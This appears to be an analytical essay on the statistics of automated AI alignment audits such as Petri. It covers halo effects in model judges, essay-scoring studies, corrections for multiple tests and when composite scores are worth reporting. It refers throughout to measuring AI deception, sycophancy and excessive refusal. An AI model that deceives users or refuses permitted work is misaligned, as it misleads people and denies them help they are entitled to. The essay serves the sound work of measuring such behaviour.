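Suppose System B is one point more deceptive than System A and identical in every other way. If B's lies lead the judge to score it 0.3 points worse on each of five other traits, the average gap across the six traits is 0.42 points instead of 0.17. Separate tests of each trait might then suggest that B is worse on all six. Adding seeds would make these false differences look more certain.

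Petri's judges could easily show a halo effect, since each one scores every trait after reading the same transcript. Anthropic found that some scores were highly correlated, such as those for "concerning" and "disappointing" behaviour. We can't tell from the correlation alone how much of it comes from the halo effect and how much from traits that really do occur together.

Better measurements exist for model judges that score human writing. In the audit *LLM Judges as Raters* (August 2026), Sunkavalli had 12 models score 977 Portuguese practice essays on the five criteria of ENEM, a Brazilian national exam, and 1,400 essays in English. Sunkavalli registered the hypotheses and main analyses before collecting any data.

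Good writers tend to do well on every criterion, so a correlation between the raw scores is weak evidence of halo. Sunkavalli therefore predicted each score from the essay's quality, the criterion's difficulty and the judge's severity, using a many-facet Rasch model, the method that Sachdeva and Boudol applied to hate speech. The model's errors in predicting a judge's scores on two different criteria had a correlation of 0.26 on average, ranging from 0.15 to 0.49 across judges.

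It is unclear whether this is worse than for people. The preregistered comparison used trained human raters of some of the English essays, whose average was 0.15. The gap of 0.116 barely exceeded the margin of 0.10 that Sunkavalli had set in advance. Sunkavalli then had the models score the same English essays on the same traits as the human raters, and analysed all the scores together. The result reversed:

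| English essays | Median halo of model judges | Halo of the two human raters |
|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Set 8 | 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

In the earlier analysis, the same human raters had values between 0.00 and 0.26. A measure that changes this much with the method of analysis cannot be used to compare studies. Sunkavalli considers the question open until someone repeats the matched comparison with a plan registered in advance.

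Sunkavalli also tested whether scoring each criterion in a separate call to the judge would reduce the halo. Among the six cheapest judges, the median halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and it fell for five of the six. Sunkavalli added this exploratory test after the registration. Lower halo does not prove that the trait scores became more accurate.

Separate calls would be expensive for Petri. In the 2025 trial, judges read transcripts 38,850 times. One call per trait would raise this to about 1.4 million, often with tens of thousands of tokens per reading. Separate calls might even make the overall score less accurate. Anthropic found that judges sometimes marked a conversation as misaligned when the instructions ruled this out, apparently because something else in it seemed worth flagging. Giving them other categories, such as "disappointing" behaviour, sometimes helped. This evidence is anecdotal,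 but it is a reason to try both methods on a sample of transcripts before choosing one.

### Overall scores and trait scores for essays

Trait scores may also agree less well with human ratings than overall scores do. Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026), in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, tested five open-weight models as judges of three collections of essays. They measured agreement with human scores by quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. These are the results for Llama 3.1 70B, the best of the five:

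| Essays | What the judge scored | Short instructions | Full scoring guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| US school students | Overall quality | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| English learners | Three traits | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| English learners | Six traits | 0.32 | 0.24 |

Agreement was highest for overall quality, but the collections also differed in their writers, scales and essays, so the comparison is not a fair one. A fair test would have judges score the same essays both ways. The effect of the instructions is easier to interpret because it was measured on the same essays. The full guide improved agreement on overall quality but reduced it on separate traits, so a researcher who adds trait scores to an audit should not assume that instructions written for an overall score will also work for traits.

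Kucia and colleagues also found that the models were often much harsher than people on traits such as grammar, and that a small sample of human scores was often enough to detect this. If a model is equally harsh towards every system, the harshness cancels out when systems are compared, but in a profile of one system it could make that system look weak on the trait.

Both studies concern human writing, so they don't show how much halo to expect from a judge reading a long conversation in which an AI system lies to its user. It could be much more than from a judge marking a school essay, or less.

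### Tests for separate traits

The simplest alternative to averaging is to test every trait separately, but running more tests makes a false alarm more likely. If nothing has changed and the errors are independent, six tests at the 5% level give a 26% chance of at least one false alarm, and 36 tests give an 84% chance. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, which raises the z-score threshold to 2.64 for six traits and 3.20 for 36. An effect of 3 standard errors would therefore not be significant in a full Petri audit. Comparing every pair of 14 systems on 36 traits would take 3,276 tests and raise the threshold to about 4.3.

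The Bonferroni correction is stricter than it needs to be when the traits are correlated. A permutation test can allow for the correlation by shuffling the data many times and recording the largest result each time. Sunkavalli used one to check whether correcting for judges' severity changed their ranking by agreement with human scores. The order reversed in 16 of 66 pairs of judges. But the largest reversal was 0.029, below the threshold of 0.107 obtained by shuffling the severity corrections, so none of the 16 was convincing.

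Researchers can avoid the correction by naming one trait in advance. In the six-trait example, this raises the chance of detecting an effect of 3 standard errors from 64% to 85%. But testing one trait cannot reveal unexpected effects on others, and finding those is the main reason to run a broad audit. To do both, researchers can use the audit to find a suspicious trait, then test only that trait on new scenarios. Anthropic has a second tool, Bloom, that suits this follow-up test. Anthropic says it takes a single behaviour and generates many scenarios to measure how often that behaviour occurs.

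A claim that an instruction affects one trait but not another requires a test of the difference between the two effects. If the effect on sycophancy has a z-score of 2.7 and the effect on deception has a z-score of 1.5, only the first is significant, but the difference between them has a z-score of 0.85, assuming independent errors. A trait-by-condition interaction tests whether the effect of a condition, such as an instruction, varies between traits. It usually needs more data than a test of one trait. If an instruction shifted only one of six traits, by 3 standard errors, the interaction test would detect the variation about 53% of the time.

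Correlated errors make the interaction easier to detect, because an error that affects all the traits equally cancels when the traits are compared. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the chance of detection rises to about 87%. But if halo spreads part of the real effect to the other traits' ratings, the interaction becomes harder to detect.

A hierarchical model estimates the effects on all the traits together and shrinks each one towards their average, as described earlier for systems. This works well if the effects are similar, but it understates an effect confined to one trait. Six traits also provide little evidence of how much the effects vary between traits.

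The next table applies each method to the six-trait example, assuming that errors are independent and that the estimates equal the true effects. The interaction statistic must exceed 11.1 to be significant.

| Analysis | 3 standard errors on one trait | 1.5 standard errors on all six |
|---|---|---|
| One trait named in advance | z = 3.00 if it is the right trait, otherwise 0 | z = 1.50, not significant |
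| Six corrected tests | One significant | None significant |
| Trait-by-condition interaction | 7.5, not significant | 0, not significant |
| Hierarchical model | Estimates of 1.3 for the affected trait and 0.3 for the others | Estimates of 1.5 for every trait |
| Average of six traits | z = 1.22, not significant | z = 3.67, significant |

None of these methods makes up for a shortage of systems.

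### When a composite is worth reporting

A score on a single trait is noisier than an average over several traits. If six trait scores have independent errors of equal size, the standard error of each score is about 2.4 times that of their average. A small study may therefore have a good chance of detecting a general improvement but no realistic chance of finding effects on separate traits.

People also have to make decisions that depend on several traits at once. Anthropic described Claude Opus 5 as its most aligned model to date on the automated audit, a claim that requires weighing one behaviour against another. If the weighting is published as a formula, readers can criticise it more easily than they could an unexplained overall impression.

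A composite score is most defensible when its traits vary together. Several measures of deception may reflect the same tendency, so averaging them loses little information, but deception and excessive refusal could easily move in opposite directions. In one of its system cards, Anthropic groups the audit results, with one group for misleading users and another for inappropriate uncooperative behaviour, among others. An average within each group would hide much less than an average over all the traits.

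Researchers often check whether traits belong together by applying the Spearman-Brown formula, with the average correlation between traits in place of the reliability of a single rating. For six traits, an average correlation of 0.1 gives a reliability of 0.40, and 0.5 gives 0.86. Halo alone can produce the higher figure, even though the judge has become worse at telling the traits apart.

With several judges, a researcher can check for halo better by correlating one judge's scores for deception with a different judge's scores for sycophancy, so that neither judge's impression affects both. If this correlation is much lower than the correlation between the two traits when one judge scores both, halo is a likely reason for the difference. Petri's 2025 trial already had five judges for every conversation, so this check would need no new ratings, though it would not detect an impression that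 all the judges share.

Reporting the separate traits alongside the composite has little downside beyond the extra space, as long as each trait has its own margin of error. The weights need reporting too, because a plain average does not give every trait equal influence. Mythos Preview scored about 1.03 for complying with deception, on a scale that starts at 1, so further improvement on that trait could lower an average of six traits by only 0.005. Dividing each trait's score by its standard deviation across systems would even out the traits' influence, but trivial differences in complying with deception would then count as much as large differences on the other traits.
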